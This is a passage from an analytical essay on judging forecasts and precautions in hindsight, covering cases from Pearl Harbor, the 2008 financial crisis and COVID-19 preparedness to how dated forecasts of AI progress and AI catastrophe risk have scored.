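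In *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), Weber and colleagues gave small and large groups a leader. After two or three rounds, this randomly selected participant made a speech urging the others to choose the action that would be best for everyone. The small groups succeeded and the large ones failed, as the researchers had predicted from earlier experiments. But the participants attributed the difference to how effective the leaders were. In a second experiment, participants in the large groups voted to replace their leaders more often, even though this cost them a little money.

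Since the researchers chose the leaders at random, differences in ability can't explain why one size of group did so much better than the other. The participants' mistake was to compare leaders without allowing for group size. The experiment doesn't show that leaders never matter. Weber also describes a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, which found that countries' economic growth changed after their leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents, especially where the leader had been an autocrat.

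The same mistake would be easy to make after an AI-driven crash. One bank might escape because its computers were too old to run the trading agents that ruined its competitors. Its chief executive could get credit for caution, even if she had been trying to replace those computers for years.

### Voters reward relief but not preparation

Voters also have to judge leaders partly by results, and they can't see the disasters that a precaution prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how this affects American presidential elections, using election results from 1988 to 2004 and records of federal spending in 3,141 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for nationwide swings.

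Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. On average, the party gained nothing from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. Yet they estimated that an average dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Even if the $15 estimate were ten times too high, the average dollar would still have been worth spending, though an additional dollar might have prevented less damage.

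Voters may give presidents more credit for disaster relief than for flood protection because relief usually goes to particular people, who know they have received it, while protection is shared and dull. The benefits of protection may also arrive after the president who paid for it has left office. Above all, voters who see a minor flood can't tell how bad it would have been without the new defences. The Y2K computer repairs were hard to judge for the same reason.

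The voters Healy and Malhotra studied may not have noticed preparedness spending, so the results don't show that they disliked it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports research that found people opposed such spending because they lacked information about its benefits, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters. If that is right, governments could win some support by explaining what their precautions achieve. Until they do, a president who cares only about votes has good reason to spend generously on repairs after a disaster rather than on preparing for it.

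Courts may therefore encourage precaution while voters discourage it. A company has reason to fear that a jury will think it should have done more, but voters give a government little credit for doing enough. AI companies and their regulators could face the same incentives, but none of these studies tested this for AI.

### The L'Aquila trial

An Italian court faced a harder version of the drawbridge case after a 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Small tremors had worried residents for months, and a local technician was predicting a larger earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, a government advisory commission on major risks met in the city. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing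 energy. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine.

Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

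Lerch and colleagues say the scientists were tried for not warning the public, and use the case as an example of people judging forecasters only after a disaster. Many scientists around the world saw the trial the same way and protested. The prosecutors accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but argued that the experts had assessed the risk superficially and falsely reassured residents. Relatives of the dead testified that families who would normally have spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor had stayed inside because officials had told them they were safe.

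The prosecutors' argument was reasonable against De Bernardinis, because his statement was already wrong when he made it. Small tremors release far too little energy to remove the danger of a large earthquake. The cost-loss rule also counts against him, because although the chance of a large earthquake that week was low, the precaution residents gave up would have meant only an uncomfortable night. The argument was much weaker against the scientists, who hadn't given the interview, and the final verdicts reflected this difference.

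The outcome still mattered a great deal. If the tremors had faded away, as they usually do, nobody would have prosecuted De Bernardinis for the same statement. The law can justify this difference, because manslaughter requires a death, but his statement would have been just as careless. Similarly, a regulator who told banks that their trading agents were safe without testing them would be at fault whether or not a crash followed.

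### When an outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey thought a fair judge could sometimes take outcomes into account. They told their students everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so the outcome should have made no difference. But judges in real life usually know less, so a bad outcome can be a clue to what they are missing.

Suppose that one AI company in ten is careless, and that careless companies have a serious accident in 20 per cent of years, against 2 per cent for careful ones. If a company has a serious accident, the chance that it is careless rises from 10 to about 53 per cent. After a year without one, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Investigators are therefore right to start with the companies that had accidents. But if test results and internal emails then show that a company took every reasonable precaution, the accident is no longer a reason to call it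 careless. The accident is still some evidence of carelessness if records are missing or the company had a motive to falsify them. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts decide haphazardly whether an outcome is relevant.

An outcome can also be evidence to use in the next decision. Suppose Duluth's officials had thought it equally likely that the yearly risk of a flood was 3 per cent or 13 per cent. Their average estimate would have been 8 per cent, too low to justify hiring an operator. A flood in the first winter would reasonably raise that estimate to about 11 per cent, high enough to justify one. The city would then have been right not to hire an operator for the first winter and right to hire one for the second. A juror who thinks the city should have used the 11 per cent estimate from the start is confusing the two decisions.

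An outcome is much weaker evidence about any one company if it happens to nearly everyone. If 10 per cent of companies were careless, and a collapse ruined 95 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the careful ones, a company's failure would raise the chance that it had been careless only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The public would probably be angriest after a collapse like that, even though each company's failure would be almost no evidence that it had been careless.

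## The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as tests of foresight and preparedness

Investigators of a real disaster already know how it ended when they read the documents and try to work out what people knew beforehand. *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, is the classic account of how misleading this can be.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, although American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for more than a year. Wohlstetter argued that officials had plenty of relevant clues, which she called signals, but had to find them among many more irrelevant ones, which she called noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, but before the event the same message could mean several things.

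In one example, Tokyo ordered its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into small areas and report which ships lay in each. The order now looks like preparation for an air raid, but American officers at the time thought the Japanese were being thorough or wanted shorter messages.

The historian David Kahn objected, in a 1991 article republished by HistoryNet, that there were no true signals for the noise to hide. Tokyo never told its diplomats about the plan, and never mentioned Pearl Harbor in a radio message to the ships that attacked it. The American codebreakers could read the main diplomatic cipher within hours, but only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in the main naval code. Between 1 August and 6 December, the Americans intercepted 59 reports on ship movements about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. When several Japanese aircraft carriers dropped out of radio traffic,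 analysts assumed they were in home waters, because they had been there when the same thing happened in February and July.

Kahn argues convincingly that nobody overlooked a message that gave the attack away. But even an inconclusive clue like the order about the harbour could reasonably have raised analysts' estimate of the chance of an attack on Hawaii from very low to low, which might have justified more patrol flights. Wohlstetter's account implies that analysts needed to sort their information better, while Kahn's implies that they needed different information, such as reports from a spy in Tokyo.

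American leaders did forecast a war. On 27 November the navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that expected a Japanese attack within days and listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the possible targets. They were right about the likelihood and timing of an attack but wrong about the place. The army's commander in Hawaii expected sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together for guards to watch, which made them easier to bomb. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, blamed "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

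### Twelve people who predicted the 2008 crisis

American house prices peaked in 2006, and mortgage defaults spread losses through the banks. In September 2008 the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers turned these losses into a worldwide crisis. That December Glenn Stevens, governor of Australia's central bank, said he did not know anyone who had predicted it. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, set out to show that some people had.

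Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, searched for predictions that met four conditions. The analysts had to explain how they reached their conclusions, and to connect a fall in property prices to a recession. They also had to have made the prediction themselves, in public, and to have attached some timing to it. Twelve people qualified. They included Robert Shiller, a Yale professor, Peter Schiff, a stockbroker, and a Danish graduate student who had written a thesis on house prices. These are six of the more specific forecasts on the list:

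| Analyst | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Baker, 2006 | US output will fall by 0.7% in 2007 | It grew by about 2%, and a recession began that December |
| Wynne Godley, 2007 | US growth will slow almost to zero by 2008, then recover towards 3% in 2009–10 | Output fell by about 2.6% in 2009 and grew by about 2.7% in 2010 |
| Fred Harrison, 2005 | British property prices will turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008 | They began to fall in late 2007 |
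| Steve Keen, 2006 | Australia will have a recession, and may already be in one | Output fell in only one quarter, in late 2008 |
| Jakob Madsen, 2003 | Worst recession since the Second World War | Denmark's economy grew until 2007 and had its worst post-war slump in 2009 |
| Nouriel Roubini, 2005 | US house prices will fall by at least 30% after inflation within three years | They fell by about that much, but took about twice as long |

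Bezemer wrote in June 2009, before some of these results were known. He supported Keen's forecast by citing the Australian central bank's expectation that the economy would shrink by 1 per cent that year, but it grew by almost 2 per cent.

The list still disproves the claim that nobody saw the crisis coming. Harrison's forecast was especially good because he named the turning point about two years ahead. He based it on an 18-year property cycle, which would put the next turning point around 2026, so his theory is due for a second test about now.

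Bezemer knew that with enough commentators, somebody will have predicted almost anything. He reasoned that lucky guessers would share no theory, whereas his twelve analysts all worried about growing debt and about wealth that came only from rising asset prices. He therefore concluded that economists should use models that track what households, companies and banks owe each other, which most official forecasting models left out. He went further in a shorter Levy Institute article, *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, saying these analysts had shown that it is feasible to identify bubbles and anticipate their effects.

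The shared theory is weaker evidence than he thought. It is hard to explain how falling house prices would cause a recession without mentioning debt, so his second condition would have produced much of the agreement even if the forecasters had been guessing. He also counted only people who had been right, which raises the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that 300 analysts thought debt was dangerously high in 2006, that 12 of them predicted the crisis, and that 60 of them had predicted one in the previous decade that never came. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has counted.) The theory would then have a poor record, even though all 12 successful forecasters shared it.

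The condition about timing was not very strict either. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, said in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". House prices kept rising for another five years, but Bezemer still included him. Bezemer excluded Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), because his 2005 warning about financial markets gave no indication of when trouble might break out. He also excluded Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, who had warned in 2004 that modern markets might be more likely to run short of cash. To their credit, neither man had claimed to know the date.

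### What Roubini and Keen predicted next

If the people on the list had unusual skill, it should show in their later forecasts. Roubini, a professor at New York University, became the best known of them. In September 2006 he told an audience at the IMF that a housing bust would lead to a deep recession. Prakash Loungani, the IMF economist who had invited him, told the New York Times Magazine for its 2008 profile *Dr. Doom* that Roubini "sounded like a madman in 2006" and "was a prophet when he returned in 2007."

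His later record is much less impressive. In March 2009 he said the S&P 500 index of American shares would probably fall to 600 or lower that year. The index had just reached its lowest close of the crisis, 676, and it ended the year at 1,115. In 2012 he warned of a "perfect storm" in the world economy in 2013, but world output grew by more than 3 per cent that year. In September 2022 he expected a "long and ugly" recession that could last throughout 2023, but the American economy grew by nearly 3 per cent in 2023.

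In *The Makings of a 2020 Recession and Financial Crisis* (2018), Roubini and Brunello Rosa gave ten reasons to expect a crisis in 2020. A deep recession came that year, but it was caused by a pandemic, which was not among the ten. By the four levels of prediction, they were right about the date but wrong about the mechanism. Roubini did better in late February 2020, when he said shares would fall by 30 to 40 per cent. Within a month American shares were about a third below their peak, although they finished the year higher than they started.

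Keen, an economist then at the University of Western Sydney, forecast that Australian house prices would fall by about 40 per cent over several years. He made a bet about it with Rory Robertson, an economist at Macquarie Bank. Prices dipped and then reached a new high in 2009. Keen honoured the bet in April 2010 by walking more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to Mount Kosciuszko.

These are among the two men's most publicised forecasts, so they aren't a fair measure of either man's record, and picking out failures can be as misleading as picking out successes. Keen may also have been right that the debt was dangerous, since the Australian government spent heavily to prevent a recession. But although both men were right about a danger in 2006, they couldn't reliably predict when the next one would arrive. Anyone who sold all their shares on Roubini's advice in March 2009 would have missed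 one of the strongest recoveries on record.

### Why the IMF gave no clear warning

Part of the IMF's job is to monitor the world economy and warn its members of danger. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined how well it had done this between 2004 and 2007. The report assessed whether the IMF had noticed the growing risks and told its members about them. It did not fault the IMF for failing to predict the crisis, its timing or its size. The evaluation therefore covers only the two easier levels of prediction.

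The IMF mostly failed to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2007 it said that world growth would stay strong and that the risks had declined since September 2006. Its Global Financial Stability Report had identified many of the problems that later proved important, but only in general terms and beneath reassuring headlines. The danger it stressed most was a sudden fall in the dollar, but during the crisis investors bought dollars for safety.

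Iceland was one of the worst cases. Its banks had grown from about 100 per cent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent. IMF staff noted this in 2007 but did not treat it as urgent, and called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". The three largest banks collapsed in October 2008.

The IMF also ignored a warning from Rajan, its own chief economist. At a conference in August 2005, he said that new financial products could make the system more fragile, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to each other. He described such a crisis as unlikely but very costly. His warning was closer to what happened than most of the forecasts on Bezemer's list, which mainly concerned households cutting their spending. Most of those who told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office why nobody had followed up the warning said staff had considered the danger improbable.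 Others said colleagues resented him for taking the lead on financial issues.

The evaluators blamed groupthink (the tendency of close-knit groups not to question shared assumptions), poor communication between departments, and a reluctance to contradict the American and British authorities. Staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on borrowing, so the evaluators did not think missing data was a main cause.

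The IMF's exercise for detecting vulnerable countries offers some support for this explanation. It began in 2001 and covered only emerging economies, although some senior staff and board members suggested in 2003 and 2004 that it should include rich ones. Some senior staff said it would have been awkward to tell rich countries' governments that they were on the list. In September 2007 the exercise gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme, though a fair test would also count the countries with such ratings that never needed help. In 2009 staff designed a version for rich countries and found that, with data from 2006, it would have flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland. The evaluators pointed out that its designers had the benefit of hindsight, as do researchers who test early-warning signals on known collapses.

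The surviving documents are strong evidence of what the IMF told its members. The evidence of why it told them this is weaker, because it comes largely from interviews after the crisis, and people are much more likely to describe a consensus as groupthink if it proved wrong. There was also some dissent, such as one board member's remark in spring 2005 that staff were describing "the calm before the storm". How much foresight that remark shows depends on how often board members had said similar things before quiet years. The IMF (2011) broadly endorsed the recommendations and repeated its earlier admission that it had not warned "in a sufficiently early, pointed, and effective way".

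### How rarely economists forecast recessions

The IMF's failure was typical. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared forecasts with results for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell. The average private forecast made in April of the year before predicted only five of them. Official forecasts were about as bad. Forecasters tended to realise that a recession year would be worse than usual, but they lowered their forecasts too slowly and underestimated the damage until the year was almost over.

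Part of the failure comes from asking for a single number. Suppose that an economy grows by 3 per cent in a normal year and shrinks by 3 per cent in a recession. If an economist thinks the chance of a recession is $p$, the average outcome she should expect is

$$3(1-p) - 3p = 3 - 6p$$

This is negative only if $p$ is above 50 per cent. Recessions occurred in roughly one year in ten across the 63 countries. An economist who saw a 30 per cent chance of a recession, about three times the usual rate, would forecast growth of 1.2 per cent and, if the recession came, would seem to have missed it completely.

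That defence can't explain why forecasts were still too high late in the year, after much of the fall had happened. An, Jalles and Loungani suggest that forecasters are reluctant to absorb good news as well as bad, since they also missed strong booms. But a record of growth forecasts can't show how many economists had seen a serious risk, because nobody had asked them for a probability.

### Pandemic warnings before COVID-19

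Warnings about pandemics were much more common than warnings about American mortgages. Bill Gates said in a 2015 talk that a highly infectious virus was the most likely thing to kill more than 10 million people in the next few decades. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, described a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The following month, a simulation in New York called Event 201 had officials and executives respond to a new coronavirus that had spread from pigs to people. After the real outbreak, the organisers had to explain that it had not been a prediction.

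These people were right that a severe pandemic was possible, and broadly right about how it would spread. Many official plans were wrong about the kind of virus. The official British inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Britain's 2017 National Risk Register treated pandemic influenza as one of the gravest threats to the country, but suggested that a new infectious disease of another kind might kill up to 100 people. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

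Most warnings gave little information about the probability of a pandemic. Four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009 suggest a base rate of about 4 per cent a year, but only the first killed as many people as COVID-19, so the rate for one that severe was nearer 1 per cent. A careful forecaster could have reached a figure in that range as easily in 1999 as in 2019. No well-known warning gave the year, and the general warnings would have sounded just as sensible if the pandemic had come in 2035.

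Between January and August 2019, the American government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic that, in the scenario, killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise, called Crimson Contagion, revealed equipment shortages and confusion over which agency was in charge. Officials had foreseen the difficulties fairly well but hadn't fixed them when COVID-19 arrived months later.

South Korea had prepared after a much smaller shock, a 2015 outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS that killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, which required believing only that something like MERS could happen again. In late January 2020, with only a few known cases, officials asked companies to develop a test for the new virus, and approved the first one in early February.

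### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which looked like an ideal test of preparedness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only published information. The questions covered outbreak prevention, detection and rapid response, the strength of the health system, compliance with international commitments, and wider risks such as political instability. The researchers weighted the answers and combined them into a score out of 100.

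The 2019 Global Health Security Index stressed that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth and New Zealand 35th. In February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that his country was ready. The United States went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, and more per person than most rich countries.

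Early studies suggested that this was part of a pattern. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had reported more cases and deaths, and the title of their paper, *Rethinking pandemic preparation*, describes the index as predictive "but in the opposite direction". Read as cause and effect, this result would mean that preparing for a pandemic made it worse. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that the scores did not predict how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it.

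There are two more likely explanations. The risk of dying from COVID-19 rose steeply with age, from roughly 1 in 10,000 infections at 25 to about 1 in 7 at 85, and rich countries with high scores have many more old people. They also test more and keep better records, so they count more of their deaths. A hypothetical comparison between two countries, each with 10 million people, shows how much this can matter:

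| | Older, richer country | Younger, poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Deaths expected from the ages of its people | 25,000 | 6,000 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

On reported deaths, the richer country did ten times worse. Excess deaths include those that nobody recorded as COVID-19, and they reduce the gap to less than two to one. Allowing for age as well makes the poorer country's result two and a half times worse. The ratio in the last row is

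$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_a N_a r_a}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of people in age group $a$ and $r_a$ is the death rate for that age group in a country chosen as the standard.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They took estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, adjusted them for age, and accounted for differences in national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, and the link was unlikely to be due to chance. It held for most parts of the index when tested separately.

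This is a better test than the early ones, but it doesn't settle the matter. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced those estimates with others from the WHO and The Economist, the link disappeared. They argued that the alternatives relied too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but nobody knows the real figures for countries with poor death records, so every estimate for them depends on a statistical model. Several members of the team had also worked on the index. An independent replication with the same result would be more persuasive.

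*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study in The Lancet, had meanwhile reached a different conclusion. It compared 177 countries, also adjusting for age and other circumstances, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the share of people who caught the virus or the share of those infected who died. Infection rates were lower where people had more trust in their government and in each other. Such trust is hard to build in an emergency, and questions about laws and laboratories are unlikely to measure it.

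Even if Ledesma and colleagues are right about the overall pattern, their result doesn't show that the American score was accurate. The United States had more excess deaths per capita than Canada, Australia or South Korea, which all ranked below it on the index and don't have much younger populations. Defenders of the index reply that it measured what countries could do, and that American leaders failed to use the capacity they had. This is plausible, and the index did rank the country near the bottom for access to healthcare. But if every bad outcome is put down to leaders not using their country's preparations, no outcome could show that the score was wrong.

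The choice of date matters as much as the choice of measure. By the end of 2020, Sweden, which had avoided strict lockdowns, had reported more than ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway. But several estimates put Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 to 2022 among the lowest in Europe, so critics and admirers of its approach could both cite accurate figures.

Ranking countries by their own death rates also leaves out the help they gave to others. American government scientists had spent years studying how to make vaccines against related coronaviruses, and their work helped companies design effective COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The vaccines saved millions of lives, mostly outside the United States, and the earlier research may have been the most valuable preparation anyone made.

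### The limits of studying disasters

Historians chose to study Pearl Harbor and the 2008 crisis because they were disasters. Cases like these can disprove sweeping claims. For example, one dated prediction is enough to disprove the claim that nobody foresaw a crisis. They can also show in detail how a warning failed to have any effect, as Rajan's did at the IMF.

Inquiries into missed crises can't show how often warnings of a crisis are right, or that a weakness found in a failed institution caused its failure. If investigators found groupthink in 80 per cent of the institutions that missed a crisis, but would also have found it in 80 per cent of those that gave good warnings, groupthink doesn't explain the failures. Investigators would have to examine both groups to find this out, and hardly anybody commissions an inquiry into an institution that did well.

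The studies of recessions and of the health index avoid this problem because they include countries and years in which nothing went badly wrong. The test of the index covers many countries but only one pandemic, and an index that did poorly with COVID-19 might do well with a disease that spreads less easily, such as Ebola. However, the scores were published before the pandemic, so nobody could adjust them to fit the deaths.

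They had not said beforehand which deaths would count, and this left room for the later dispute. Anyone now rating how well banks are prepared for a failure of their AI systems could avoid the same argument by naming the measure in advance, such as the number of hours customers cannot make payments.

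## How dated forecasts about AI have scored

Some forecasts about AI named a measure and a date, and researchers have checked many of them against what happened. Almost none of these forecasts concern a collapse. Most are about how well AI systems would do on particular tests, so they help here only if people who forecast AI progress well are also good judges of its dangers.

### The tournament of 2022

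The Forecasting Research Institute tried to compare these two skills in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions a year or two ahead. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, and then in mixed teams.

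A forecast about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

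Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Like forecasts of extinction, these figures can't be used as forecasts of a sudden AI-driven collapse, because a catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

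The gap between the experts and the superforecasters may partly reflect who took part. Only about 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists. Readers discussing *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42 per cent of all the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

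The readers also noted a disturbing result from a survey of the public. When the institute asked for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less suggestible. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it, so a figure like 0.38 per cent may partly reflect how the question was asked.

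Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to four results that occurred.

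| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

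Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate technology questions, so their better AI forecasts may not mean they understood technology better. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They may have expected every technology to advance faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

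Individual participants in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions also make anyone who always puts the risk of collapse at zero look better than they should.

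The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. With so few questions, the measure of accuracy was noisy and could have hidden a weak relation. But another result suggests that noise isn't the only problem. The participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, and if two people expect the same things to happen by 2030, events up to 2030 can't show which of them is right about 2100.

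In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two camps. One camp put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the other at 0.12 per cent. The institute asked them to work together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Such questions would be more useful than another round of benchmark forecasts, if enough of them exist.

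These results also weaken the case for trusting participants who were good at predicting each other's views. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent, well below the whole group's figure. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts on this measure mainly because they could predict other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

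### Right in 2016, wrong in 2022

A good forecasting record can also result from lucky timing. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the scientists had correctly predicted the year AI would be able to write a high-school history essay.

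Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different scientists. Alexander judged that nine milestones came earlier than this panel expected and none came later. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the panel had put between four and ten years away. The panel expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

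Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of AI progress and gave whatever delay sounded reasonable. A scientist who always says "in about six years" will look prescient only if asked about six years before the event. Between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if everyone had given the same delay both times, so the explanation is probably about half right. But anyone checking the record before 2022 would have thought these scientists were excellent forecasters.

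### Too slow, and occasionally too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects monthly forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The early results resemble those of the tournament. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

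In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

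Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared many such forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest behind. AI experts had done better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies had been too fast, though not by much: what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. These are some of the results he gives, including his own misses:

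| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
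| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | Apparently in September 2026 |

The last result still needs formal validation. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, so his forecast would have a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution is validated.

He gives two reasons for his misses. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the change didn't last. He had also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, which made a rise from 2 to 4 per cent look tiny. But that rise is a doubling, and a system that keeps doubling its score will soon go from 10 to 20.

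Some forecasts expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, though he apparently missed the date by only nine months. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of that year.

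The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 that ends in superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its creators, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that real progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Todd puts it at between 70 and 90 per cent. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

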